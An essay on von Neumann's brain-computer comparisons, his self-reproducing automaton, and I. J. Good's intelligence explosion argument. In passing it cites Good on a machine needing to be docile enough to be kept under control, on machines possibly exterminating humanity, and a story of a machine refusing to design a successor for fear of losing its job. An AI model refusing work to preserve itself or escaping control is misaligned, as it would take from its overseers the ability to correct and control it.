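The Churchlands noted in 2000 that microchips had eliminated the brain's advantage in size, at least on a flat surface. Engineers can now use parts that are both numerous and fast, whereas von Neumann expected them to have to choose. Processors built for AI perform vast numbers of multiplications in parallel, and many of these processors use low-precision numbers. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits, which is about the precision von Neumann attributed to the nervous system. In 1956 he wrote that no known computing machine operated reliably at such low precision.

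Energy use is harder to compare. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the brain's number of synapses by their average firing rate and divides by 20 watts, twice von Neumann's figure for the brain's power use, to get 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations a second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fall below the lower number, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it, and Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to close within about a decade. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives figures of 40,000 trillion operations a second per watt for the brain and 0.78 trillion for Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020, which would make the brain about 50,000 times more efficient. The two sources' figures for the brain differ by a factor of more than a thousand, far more than their figures for a chip plausibly could.

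Olin-Ammentorp also compares whole tasks. A person speaking 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules a word, and large language models running on ordinary data-center chips use less. The calculation attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive. It also leaves out the energy used for learning. Training a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

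These disagreements depend on what counts as one operation in a brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that neurons are noisy and do not do arithmetic on digital numbers, so any figure involves translating brain activity into computer operations. It adopts researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a figure ten times higher and says that the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) models the brain as computing hardware and gets the highest totals. The total in the first row below is calculated from von Neumann's numbers, though he did not work it out himself.

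| Source of the figures | What it counts | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | 10¹⁰ neurons, each acting every 0.015 seconds | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Olin-Ammentorp | synapses, at the average firing rate | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | computation needed for brain-like competence | 10¹⁵ |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | synaptic events treated as arithmetic | 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
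| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | capacity of a hardware model of the brain | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸ |

One consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 4090, performs 82.5 trillion operations a second on 450 watts. That exceeds the lowest modern estimate in the table but falls short of the highest by a factor of about 75,000, so any forecast of when computers will match the brain depends on which estimate it uses. Simulating the brain's cells is a different and probably larger task than matching its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that a moderately detailed simulation of a human brain would need a computing cluster close in capability to Colossus, the AI company xAI's large installation.

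Von Neumann expected memory to be harder for artificial machines than for brains, and this has held up well. According to the same report, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of moving data in and out of memory has grown only 1.6-fold. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows by a factor of 243 in ten years and memory speed by a factor of about 10. Olin-Ammentorp's example is Nvidia's H100 chip, which moves up to 3.3 terabytes a second from its main memory. At that speed, reading a 10-gigabyte language model once takes about 3 milliseconds, and the chip must do this for each piece of text it produces. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the model serves them all. This saves energy but makes each user wait longer between words. The brain works without such batches, and Olin-Ammentorp estimates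 that its synapses hold 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the largest of the 170 chips.

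## Did von Neumann argue that speed alone is not enough?

In the two works where readers would most expect it, von Neumann does not say that a machine needs more than speed to be intelligent. The earlier is *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behavior. The later is *The Computer & the Brain*. Both compare computers with nervous systems at length. The argument that people credit to him is a reconstruction that combines passages about the organization of the brain, the limits of logic and the lack of a theory of complicated machines.

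That verdict covers only these two works. Istrail and Marcus say that the 1948 lecture and the paper "Probabilistic Logics" (1956) outline von Neumann's unfinished research program. His other writings and talks on computers include a 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a 1954 address on IBM's NORC computer, and 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Shannon's *Von Neumann's contributions to automata theory* (1958) lists another, a December 1949 talk called "The future of high-speed computing". Anyone who credits him with the claim outright should be able to cite a sentence from one of these works.

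### The argument in six steps

The reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Electronic parts are far faster than neurons, yet the brain is a much more complicated automaton than any computer. In the lecture, von Neumann calls computers "smaller in the sense which really matters".
2. Speed is not the most important difference. In the book, he counts size and speed among the "more superficial" dissimilarities and looks for deeper ones in control and overall organization.
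3. The brain's organization differs in kind from a computer's. He describes it in the book as highly parallel, with few successive steps, and ends by arguing that its language is not the language of mathematics.
4. Engineers lack a theory of complicated automata. In the lecture, he thinks it unlikely that they can build much more complex machines without one, and "inconceivable" that they can build one as complex as the brain.
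5. Some of the brain's abilities may have no description simpler than the brain's own wiring. His example in the lecture is seeing that two shapes are alike.
6. Faster parts neither supply the missing theory nor make it unnecessary. He says this in neither work.

If all six are true, speed alone will not give a machine the abilities of a brain. The last step needs stating, even though it may seem to follow from the need for a theory, because faster machines might help people find the theory or get results without one. Von Neumann conceded in the lecture that engineers had so far managed without a theory in a "rough, empirical manner". He expected this to fail with more elaborate automata, but he did not ask whether much faster machines would change that.

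The first two steps are also weaker than they look. In 1948 a large computer had about a millionth as many switching parts as the brain, and the speed of vacuum tubes could not make up for the difference. Part of the gap was therefore a shortage of parts, which better hardware could reduce. One of the deeper differences, parallel versus serial operation, also depends on the superficial ones, because von Neumann inferred it from the size and speed of the parts.

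### The missing theory

Von Neumann told his audience in Pasadena that three things limited how complicated a machine engineers could build. The parts were too large and too unreliable, and he blamed both problems on materials inferior to those in living tissue. The third limit, which was "of an intellectual, and not physical, character", was the lack of a proper mathematical theory of automata.

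Formal logic as it stood could not fill the gap. A logician asks whether a result follows in a finite number of steps, not whether that number is ten or too large to complete in practice. Von Neumann gave two reasons why the number matters for real automata. People build machines to deliver results within a certain time, and every operation has a small chance of going wrong.

The first reason favors speed, since a faster machine can complete a longer chain of reasoning before time runs out.

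The second reason comes closest to an argument that speed is not enough, although it concerns reliability, not intelligence. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might need 10¹² operations for a typical problem. Telephone engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed only once in 10⁹ operations. At that rate the computer would make about a thousand errors per problem, any of which might ruin the answer. A machine performing a million operations a second would make an error about every 17 minutes. If its parts became a thousand times faster but no more reliable, it would make one every second. It would still complete only about a billion operations between errors, so the extra speed would not let it finish a longer calculation correctly.

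An organism keeps running when a part fails, limits the damage and makes repairs at leisure. Computer engineers instead designed machines so that any fault would show at once and someone could step in, because a machine that had begun to fail would probably get worse. Their methods for tracing a fault also assumed that there was only one. Von Neumann called this approach "overcaution, generated by ignorance". He expected a better theory of logic to count the steps in a chain of reasoning and allow each step a small probability of failure. That theory would be closer to thermodynamics than to the logic of his day.

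Engineers went on to build far more complicated computers without waiting for this theory. In *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*, an online discussion of the lecture, one commenter calls his prediction "comically wrong", arguing that engineers simply improved the hardware until its errors hardly mattered. Another replies that in 1956 von Neumann himself showed how to build reliable switching circuits from less reliable ones, and guesses that he had changed his mind.

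The simplest way to do this is to run three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer. If each copy errs independently with a small probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability about 3*p*², so an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a million. The circuit that counts the votes can also fail, so a full treatment is harder.

The other half of von Neumann's proposal, a logic that counts steps, fared better. A third commenter notes that it sounds like complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

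### Seeing that two things are alike

The fifth step comes from von Neumann's discussion of a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They imagined a network of simplified neurons, each with a threshold of one or two. A neuron sends a pulse after a fixed delay if the number of exciting pulses it receives at once reaches its threshold and it receives no inhibiting pulse. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a finite network of such neurons can produce any behavior that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

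People had often claimed that the brain does things no mechanism could do. Von Neumann said the theorem "puts an end to this", at least for any ability the doubter can fully describe. He thought it was still an open question whether the network would be too large to be practical, and whether some behavior might be impossible to put fully into words.

Von Neumann illustrated the second question with triangles. It is easy to describe how an organism might classify any two straight-sided triangles as the same kind of thing. The description gets longer as it grows to cover triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that are only patches of shading, and its boundaries never become quite definite. Recognizing triangles is only a tiny part of recognizing likeness in general. He said there was no basis for guessing whether a full definition of visual analogy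 would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some impractical number.

He then suggested that looking for such a definition might be futile. Something this complicated may be its own simplest description, so the shortest way to define visual likeness might be to list the connections in the visual part of the brain. He hedged this claim ("it is possible", "not at all unlikely"), and he still believed that understanding the brain required a new logical theory. But he expected logic to become more like neurology, much more than the reverse.

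When the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked him afterwards about the requirement that a behavior be put into words, von Neumann answered with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists spend 10 or 20 years describing everything the nervous system visibly does. McCulloch and Pitts's method would then give them a network that does the same things, but it might be too large to fit in the physical universe. "Haven't we lost the true problem in the process?" he asked. The real task was to find a network that would fit in a skull and run on the energy the body can supply.

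The thought experiment supports the reconstruction quite well. If a machine needs more parts than the universe can hold, making each part a thousand times faster helps little, and the machine needs a better design. But von Neumann was describing an obstacle to specifying an ability in words. The brain's wiring is finite, and nothing in the lecture rules out copying it or arriving at something similar without writing a definition.

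### One machine can imitate another

The best evidence against the reconstruction is in *The Computer & the Brain* itself. Von Neumann distinguishes two kinds of code. A complete code specifies everything a machine is to do, in orders that the machine itself can carry out. A short code makes one machine behave like another. It has the first machine examine each order, work out what the second machine would have done with it, and then produce the same effect, perhaps through a long series of its own operations. He credits Turing with the discovery that a machine can imitate any other in this way. (The name "short code" comes from programmers, who wanted to write more briefly than a machine's own orders allowed.)

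If a brain is an automaton, a serial computer with enough time and memory could imitate it, even if the two are organized very differently. Kurzweil draws this natural conclusion in his foreword to *The Computer and the Brain*, but von Neumann does not draw it in the book itself. He uses short codes there to suggest how conscious mathematics might run on top of the brain's own language.

Speed matters a great deal if a machine has to imitate the brain's neurons. By von Neumann's figures, these perform about 7 × 10¹¹ actions a second. A machine that performs one operation every microsecond would need about eight days to imitate one second of this activity, even if each action took only a single operation. The fastest components von Neumann expected within a decade would take 10⁻⁹ seconds per operation, which would cut the time to about eleven minutes. The only other change needed would be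 far more memory than any computer of the 1950s had.

But the machine can imitate only what someone has described to it. In the lecture, von Neumann compares Turing's universal automaton to a reader who follows the instructions in a dictionary and a grammar. To make it act like another automaton, the user has to supply a description of that automaton and the orders it would have received. Von Neumann thought nobody had such a description of the brain. Imitation by code therefore refutes the claim that a serial machine has the wrong organization to be intelligent, but it does not refute the fourth and fifth steps, because even a very fast machine cannot imitate the brain without a description of it.

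The physicist E. T. Jaynes reported that when someone objected that there are things a machine cannot do, von Neumann asked to hear precisely what they were and offered to build a machine that did them. The wording comes from Jaynes, just as the remark about a singularity comes from Ulam. However, von Neumann made the same argument in print when he discussed McCulloch and Pitts, so the substance of the reply is credible. His offer required a precise description, which is a demanding condition, though the reply is often quoted as a boast about machines. By von Neumann's own account, nobody could say precisely what seeing a likeness involves.

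### What speed had already done

Von Neumann had practical reasons to value speed. Ulam describes a calculation at Los Alamos that followed the course of a thermonuclear reaction and took more than a billion elementary operations. A person performing one operation every ten seconds, without a break, would have taken more than 300 years. The physicists only wanted to know whether the reaction would spread. Informed guesses and hand calculation could help answer that, but the physicists needed the full computation to be more confident.

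In this example, a fast machine does more of what people could already do in principle. Ulam also makes the stronger claim that machines thousands of times faster than hand calculation "invite the invention of entirely new methods", and he writes that nobody was more aware of this than von Neumann. His example is the Monte Carlo method, which the two men used to estimate a quantity by random sampling.

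Suppose a mathematician wants to know what fraction of a ten-dimensional cube lies inside some complicated region. The traditional approach is to lay a regular grid over the cube and count the grid points inside the region, but with ten points along each side the grid has ten billion points. The Monte Carlo method picks points at random and counts how many land inside. If the true fraction is a half, 10,000 random points will typically give it to within about half a percentage point. Nobody would choose to do this by hand, but it becomes the sensible method once a machine can test points quickly. It also works for problems such as particles diffusing through an irregular container. The machine follows many random paths, so the mathematician need not solve the equations directly.

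Here speed changed which methods were worth inventing, and some problems became solvable as a result. That is a fairly serious difficulty for the sixth step, because if speed can lead to new methods in mathematics, it might also lead to new methods for building intelligent machines. But Ulam was writing about mathematical analysis, and it was people who invented the Monte Carlo method, though the fast machine gave them a reason to.

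Sejnowski (1987) observes that a conventional computer could in principle simulate any parallel design, given enough time. But researchers can fully test a method only by running it, so they tend to study methods that suit their machines. Parallel hardware had led them to new algorithms, which they had overlooked partly because these were inefficient on a computer of von Neumann's design.

### Three readings

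Later readers have drawn quite different conclusions from *The Computer & the Brain*. Frank Rosenblatt, the earliest of the three considered here, was a psychologist developing the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to sort patterns. He opened a 1958 paper with a quotation from the book's last pages. Language Log's *Brain Wars* (2016) reproduces the quotation with his comments. Rosenblatt took von Neumann to mean that the brain needs a different kind of mathematics, "primarily statistical in nature". He wrote that models of the brain as a strictly logical device had failed because they needed either an impossible number of parts or wiring far more exact than anything in a real nervous system.

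Von Neumann's text supports most of this. He calls the brain's system of notation statistical, and he suggests that relationships between many trains of pulses might carry information, along with the frequency of each train. But he was describing brains, and he nowhere recommends building statistical machines. Rosenblatt himself took the step from that description to the perceptron. Rosenblatt's quotation also replaces a clause with an ellipsis. There, von Neumann says that the language in question may correspond to a short code. Someone who read only the quotation would not learn that von Neumann had just explained how one kind of machine can imitate another.

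In their foreword, Paul and Patricia Churchland stress the difference in architecture. If the brain were a serial digital machine, they write, it would be a "computational tortoise" because its neurons are slow, and a dunce because they are imprecise. It avoids both problems by doing a great many things at once. Von Neumann's passages on parallel operation and on the low logical depth of the brain's language support this. The Churchlands go beyond his text when they say the brain multiplies a long list of firing rates by a huge table of connection strengths. They present this as a modern account that fits von Neumann's speculation, and they warn that it may prove badly wrong.

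For the Churchlands, the right organization comes first, and speed then multiplies what it can do. They estimate that an electronic copy of a brain, made synapse for synapse, would run about a million times faster than the original and could complete a year's train of thought in thirty seconds.

Kurzweil makes the strongest claim and gives the least support for it. He writes that von Neumann "had confidence" that both the hardware and the software of human intelligence would eventually exist, and that this was why von Neumann prepared the lectures, but he cites no passage. Von Neumann gives a different reason in his introduction, where he says his main aim is to show how studying the nervous system may change people's understanding of mathematics and logic.

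Some indirect evidence supports Kurzweil. In her preface to the book, von Neumann's widow Klara recalls that he and his colleagues tried to imitate some known operations of the living brain when they designed their computer at Princeton. She adds that he lectured on the possibility of copying a very simplified model of the brain in machines, and that he meant to develop these thoughts in the book. Her account shows that he was interested in brain-like machines, but in 1948 he had called a machine as complex as the brain inconceivable without a theory that did not yet exist. Perhaps he expected someone to find the theory, but he does not say so in either work.

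None of the three says that von Neumann plainly claimed speed is not enough. The Churchlands and Rosenblatt come nearest, because both think he found something about the brain that a faster serial computer would lack. The Churchlands stay closest to his writing on organization, and Rosenblatt to his writing on statistics.

### What present neural networks do to the argument

Today's AI systems are neural networks that share several features with the brain as von Neumann described it. They are highly parallel, they store what they have learned in the strengths of very many connections, and many of them run at low numerical precision. Von Neumann looks far-sighted on the third step of his argument, because systems organized this way have succeeded at tasks such as recognizing images, where hand-written rules did poorly.

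However, nearly all of these networks run on digital chips controlled by stored programs, so one machine is imitating another. A commenter on Language Log made this point about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at Go. He wrote that the trillions of arithmetic operations behind each move match nothing in a biological brain, and that only the processes at the level above them resemble human thought. A fast machine could thus take on, through its program, the organization that von Neumann considered deeper than speed.

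His argument that low precision keeps the brain from relying on long chains of steps has held up less well. Language Log calls it ironic that the statistical approach he inspired became known as deep learning. A typical network in 2016 had only 5 to 10 layers, which is still shallow, but training it took millions or even billions of steps, each building on the results of those before. Using a network can also require a long chain of steps. A language model writes text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, so even a network with 10 layers would go through 10,000 successive layers of computation to write 1,000 pieces.

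Low precision rules out long chains of steps only if errors grow from one step to the next. If every step adds a new error of 1 percent and also enlarges the existing error by 5 percent, the total reaches 100 percent after 37 steps. If each step instead shrinks the existing error by 10 percent before adding the new one, the total never exceeds 10 percent, however long the chain. Von Neumann was thinking of the calculations he knew best, in which errors often grow. The linguist Mark Liberman remarks on Language Log that in some other kinds of processing errors do not seem to accumulate, and that noise can even help. As far as Liberman knew, nobody had yet written the theory of such computations.

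That remark counts against the fourth step. Von Neumann thought that engineers would need an advanced theory before they could build much more complicated automata, but they have since built enormous neural networks by training them, while the theory lagged behind. To get a network to recognize triangles, a programmer shows it many labeled examples instead of defining "triangle" in words, and a learning procedure adjusts the connections a little at a time until the answers are mostly right.

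The result looks much like what von Neumann suspected about visual analogy. Nobody has a short verbal definition of what the trained network responds to, and the most exact description available is the full list of its connection strengths. But in these two works at least, he seems not to have foreseen that a machine could arrive at such a list without anyone first describing the ability or copying a brain. Training takes a vast number of operations and would have been hopeless on the computers of 1948. Contrary to the sixth step, fast hardware therefore helped make his missing theory unnecessary, but only because people had also invented a learning procedure.

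## Where did the idea of an intelligence explosion come from?

Von Neumann once used the word "explosive" about machines that build other machines, in December 1949, in the last of his five lectures at the University of Illinois. In that lecture he described an automaton that could reproduce itself. The lectures came out only in 1966, after Burks had reconstructed them from listeners' notes and a poor typescript of a recording that no longer exists. Their exact wording is therefore less certain than that of anything von Neumann published himself.

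### A machine that builds a copy of itself

The automata in von Neumann's earlier lectures all produced something unlike themselves. A Turing machine, for example, writes on a tape but does not make another Turing machine. He now imagined an automaton floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up, identify and join together. He had to choose the parts carefully, because using whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, and using atoms would turn the problem into one of physics and chemistry. In lectures to a few friends in June 1948, he had described eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a girder, a muscle that shrank to zero length when stimulated, an organ that welded parts together and another that cut them apart.

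The automaton might reproduce by inspecting an object and copying it. Von Neumann thought this would be complicated, because the parts of an object connect in every direction and it is hard even to keep track of those already recorded. He preferred to have the automaton work from a description, a list of building steps in binary code. A chain of girders could carry the code, with a side piece at a joint for a 1 and none for a 0. The design has four components:

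- a constructor, A, which follows the description of any object and builds the object, using up the description as it goes;
- a copier, B, which turns one description into two;
- a controller, C, which sets B and A to work in turn, ties the new object to a copy of its description, and cuts the pair loose;
- the description itself, written φ(*X*) for an object *X*.

Given the description φ(*X*), the first three components together produce *X* with a copy of φ(*X*) attached. Von Neumann chose A + B + C as *X*. The copier makes two copies of φ(A + B + C), the constructor uses up one to build a second A + B + C, and the controller attaches the other to the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. The old machine has lost its description and can build nothing more. Burks points out that if the copier makes three copies at the start, the old machine can keep one and reproduce again.

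The automaton must both follow the description to build its offspring and copy it, because offspring without a description could build nothing. Adding instructions for making the description would not remove the need for copying, since the description would then have to contain a complete account of itself, including that account, and so on without end. The copier avoids this regress by duplicating the marks without acting on them. Von Neumann denied that his reasoning was circular, since he had defined A, B and C to work with any *X* before he chose this description as *X*.

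Living cells use DNA in the same two ways: they copy it before they divide, and they follow it when they make proteins. Istrail and Marcus point out in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers* that von Neumann had worked out the scheme in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner as saying that the code contains "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself". DNA can't build anything on its own, just as φ(*X*) can't build anything without A.

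### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann wanted the self-reproducing automaton to resolve a contradiction between two things that seemed obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for building it, so complication ought to fall with every generation. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and they descended from much simpler ancestors.

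Von Neumann proposed that an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself unless it has some minimum number of parts. Above that threshold, it can build others as complicated as itself or more so, and synthesis, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was in the millions for the kind of parts he had in mind.

Von Neumann used the "complication" of an automaton to mean "how involved its purposive operations are", or how difficult the things it can do are. He had no way to measure this, so he counted parts instead. A bacterium is above the threshold, since it reproduces and its descendants can evolve into something more elaborate, though nobody would call it intelligent. The argument does not depend on speed either. An automaton that took a century to build each successor would still be above the threshold if the successors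 grew more complicated, and von Neumann gave no rate for the process he called explosive.

Von Neumann's construction shows that complication need not fall from parent to offspring, but not that it will rise. To produce something extra, he added an arbitrary automaton D to the description. If A + B + C starts with φ(A + B + C + D), it builds A + B + C + D, which has more parts than its parent. But someone had to give the parent the description of D, and von Neumann conceded that a description is as complex as the thing it describes.

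The only other source of novelty in the lecture is random change. A change to the part of the description that covers D gives the next machine a different device, D′, which it passes on, while a change to the part that covers A, B or C makes the next generation sterile. Von Neumann observed that even such a primitive system could have heritable mutations, most of them probably lethal, but he did not say what would make D′ better than D.

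In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann asked whether automata could progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He promised positive answers to his questions about construction and self-reproduction, but said this question first had to be stated more clearly, particularly what "efficiency" meant. He seems to have done little or no work on the manuscript after 1953, and he never finished it.

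*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century, says that von Neumann saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to produce complex automata that could solve real problems. That would put him closer to the later idea of machines that improve machines. However, in the passage it cites, he lists these questions without stating any such purpose.

### From reproduction to intelligence

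In 1951 Turing warned that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". He expected people to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could still turn off the power at strategic moments. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes this as an early statement of the idea of artificial superintelligence. In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that machines would probably soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think. In the warning that Wilks quotes, machines play no part in designing their successors.

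The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch came closer to the idea in 1952. He described von Neumann's proposal for a machine that could assemble another like itself, copy its program into the new machine and release it. He explained that a sufficiently complex machine need not make simpler ones, and added that because such a machine could learn, it could make others "better adapted to its environment". Learning explained why the next machine would be better, which von Neumann's random mutations had not. But once a machine is well adapted to a stable environment, its successors have little left to gain, so McCulloch's passage describes improvement but not an intelligence explosion.

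Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, reviewed a book on computers by Douglas Hartree in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*. He wrote that a machine would probably go from being people's intellectual inferior to their superior if it "could do its own programming" (Good, 1951). He also thought Hartree had overlooked that if future computers could think for themselves, as Hartree speculated, then presumably so could those designed before 1948, though perhaps inconveniently. Good thought they would need a suitable program and a supply of random numbers, and he did not mention faster parts.

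In a 1959 research lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good said that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

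In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched how machines might bring about an "explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than ever before. He thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. The explosive development would follow, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978. He believed that better computers and, especially, better programming were speeding up the work.

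### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from a later paper, which grew out of talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences for the argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
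2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

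The third step is reasonable if "better" means better than a person could design. But the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine that was better at design than any single engineer might still do worse than a whole industry, at least until people could afford to run many copies of it.

The fourth step needs much more than each machine being able to design a better one, because the improvements may shrink or take longer. Suppose that a single number measures design ability, and that each machine takes a year to design a successor 50 percent better than itself. After ten years the latest machine is about 58 times as good as the first. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 percent and so on, every machine is still better than the one before, but none is ever more than 2.4 times as good as the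 first. If the improvements stay at 50 percent but each design takes twice as long as the last, ten generations take 1,023 years.

All three cases fit Good's premises, but only the first looks like an explosion. Good needed a further premise, that a machine better than people at design can keep making large enough improvements quickly enough. He didn't state it, and wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out assumptions of this kind, and economists have looked for evidence on them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with Good's paragraph and treats how fast a mind's intelligence grows when it uses that intelligence to improve itself as an open problem.

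Good had reasons for expecting improvement to continue. In 1962 he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He wondered whether too large a brain, like too large a business, might become impossible to organize, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. But he found other explanations more acceptable. The head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, and neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise. These are limits on bodies, and a machine could be larger.

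In 1965 Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This is a reason to think that machine intelligence would not stop at the human level, but it does not show how much each later generation of machines would improve on the last.

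An editor of the 1962 book had already raised part of the difficulty in a note at the end of Good's chapter, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection applies just as well to chip design, where a cleverer designer may still be slow to find the next improvement if it is hard enough to find.

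In 1966 the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. His machine would improve both itself and its model of itself. Good had suggested something similar in reply to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. The gains from improving one machine can shrink just as the gains from building a series of machines can, so this version of the argument has the same gap.

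### What Good thought the machine would need

Most of the 1965 paper is about memory, language and the brain. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, perhaps a million times the rate of a neuron. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, which work in parallel. By his figures, a machine that did one thing at a time would be about 5,000 times slower than the cortex. He therefore thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". He suggested linking its artificial neurons by tiny radios, tuned more accurately for stronger connections.

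This is much the same comparison von Neumann made, and Good was careful not to treat it as proof. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain's efficiency must depend partly on redundancy, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. In 1962 he had also allowed that electronic parts a million times as fast as neurons might make an ultraintelligent machine cheaper than he had estimated. But he did not expect speed to be the main ingredient.

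He was more impressed by human recall. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of his day could already store that many. Finding the right statement at the right moment was much harder, and he guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at this task.

The machine would also need ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. In Good's theory of meaning, a listener who hears a slightly garbled word works out which word it was and remembers that, which takes less memory than storing the sound. Good called this regeneration and thought that understanding a statement worked in a similar way, with meaning serving to save effort. People often remember a passage's meaning for a long time but seldom its wording. To explain how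 a brain might do this physically, he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons, called cell assemblies, form the basis of thought.

Good did not expect engineers to write all this knowledge of meaning into the machine. If they chose the right parameters for an artificial neural network and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs, the network would "largely take care of it". The machine would learn like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. Each time a connection contributed to a successful result, it would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and a connection unused for some time would have a small chance of weakening. Engineers would find the right design by a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment. Good was prepared to start without fundamental insights into a theory of information. In his Illinois lectures, von Neumann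 had thought it quite possible that engineers were near the limit of what they could build without such insights, though he warned that such statements can sound ridiculous five years later.

Good wrote that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He compared this with an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative.

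### Did Good take the idea from von Neumann?

The two men's ideas are less alike than they sound, though both involve a threshold, machines that build better machines, and something explosive.

| | von Neumann, 1949 | Good, 1959 to 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | enough parts, perhaps millions | a machine good enough at design, later one far better than any person at all intellectual work |
| Source of improvement | a richer description, or a random change in one | deliberate design by the machine |
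| What grows | complication | intelligence, and with it science |
| Pace | not stated | far faster than in any science before |

Good did not name von Neumann as a source of the idea. When he introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion", he cited three earlier texts, all his own: the 1951 review, the 1959 lecture and the 1962 chapter. The 1965 paper lists more than a hundred works, including 29 by Good but none by von Neumann, McCulloch or Ulam. Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark about a singularity had been in print since 1958.

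A missing citation is weak evidence, however. Turing is not on the list either, although Good had worked with him and had opened the 1962 chapter with Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In that paper, Turing compares some minds to an atomic pile above its critical size, because one idea presented to them sets off many others, and asks whether a machine could be like that. Good could therefore have taken the ideas of a threshold and a chain reaction from Turing rather than von Neumann.

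Good certainly knew of von Neumann. His 1951 review mentions a notation for circuits named after McCulloch, Pitts, von Neumann and Turing, which shows that he knew of von Neumann's work on computers but not that he knew of his theory of self-reproduction. Good could have read about that theory in von Neumann's Pasadena lecture, published in 1951, or in a 1955 article that the mathematician John Kemeny based partly on the theory. But the sentence containing "explosive" was not published until 1966, seven years after Good began writing of an "explosion", so he cannot have taken the word from the published lectures.

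The links to Turing are much better documented. According to Istrail and Marcus, von Neumann supported Turing's application for a Princeton fellowship in 1937, offered him a job as his assistant the next year, and by 1946 was telling his collaborators to read Turing's paper on computable numbers. When he explained the self-reproducing automaton to an audience in Illinois, von Neumann said he was coming "quite close to Turing's trick" with universal automata. Both he and Good acknowledged a debt to Turing in print, but the case that Good also owed a debt to von Neumann rests on the similarity of their ideas and Good's opportunities to learn of von Neumann's.

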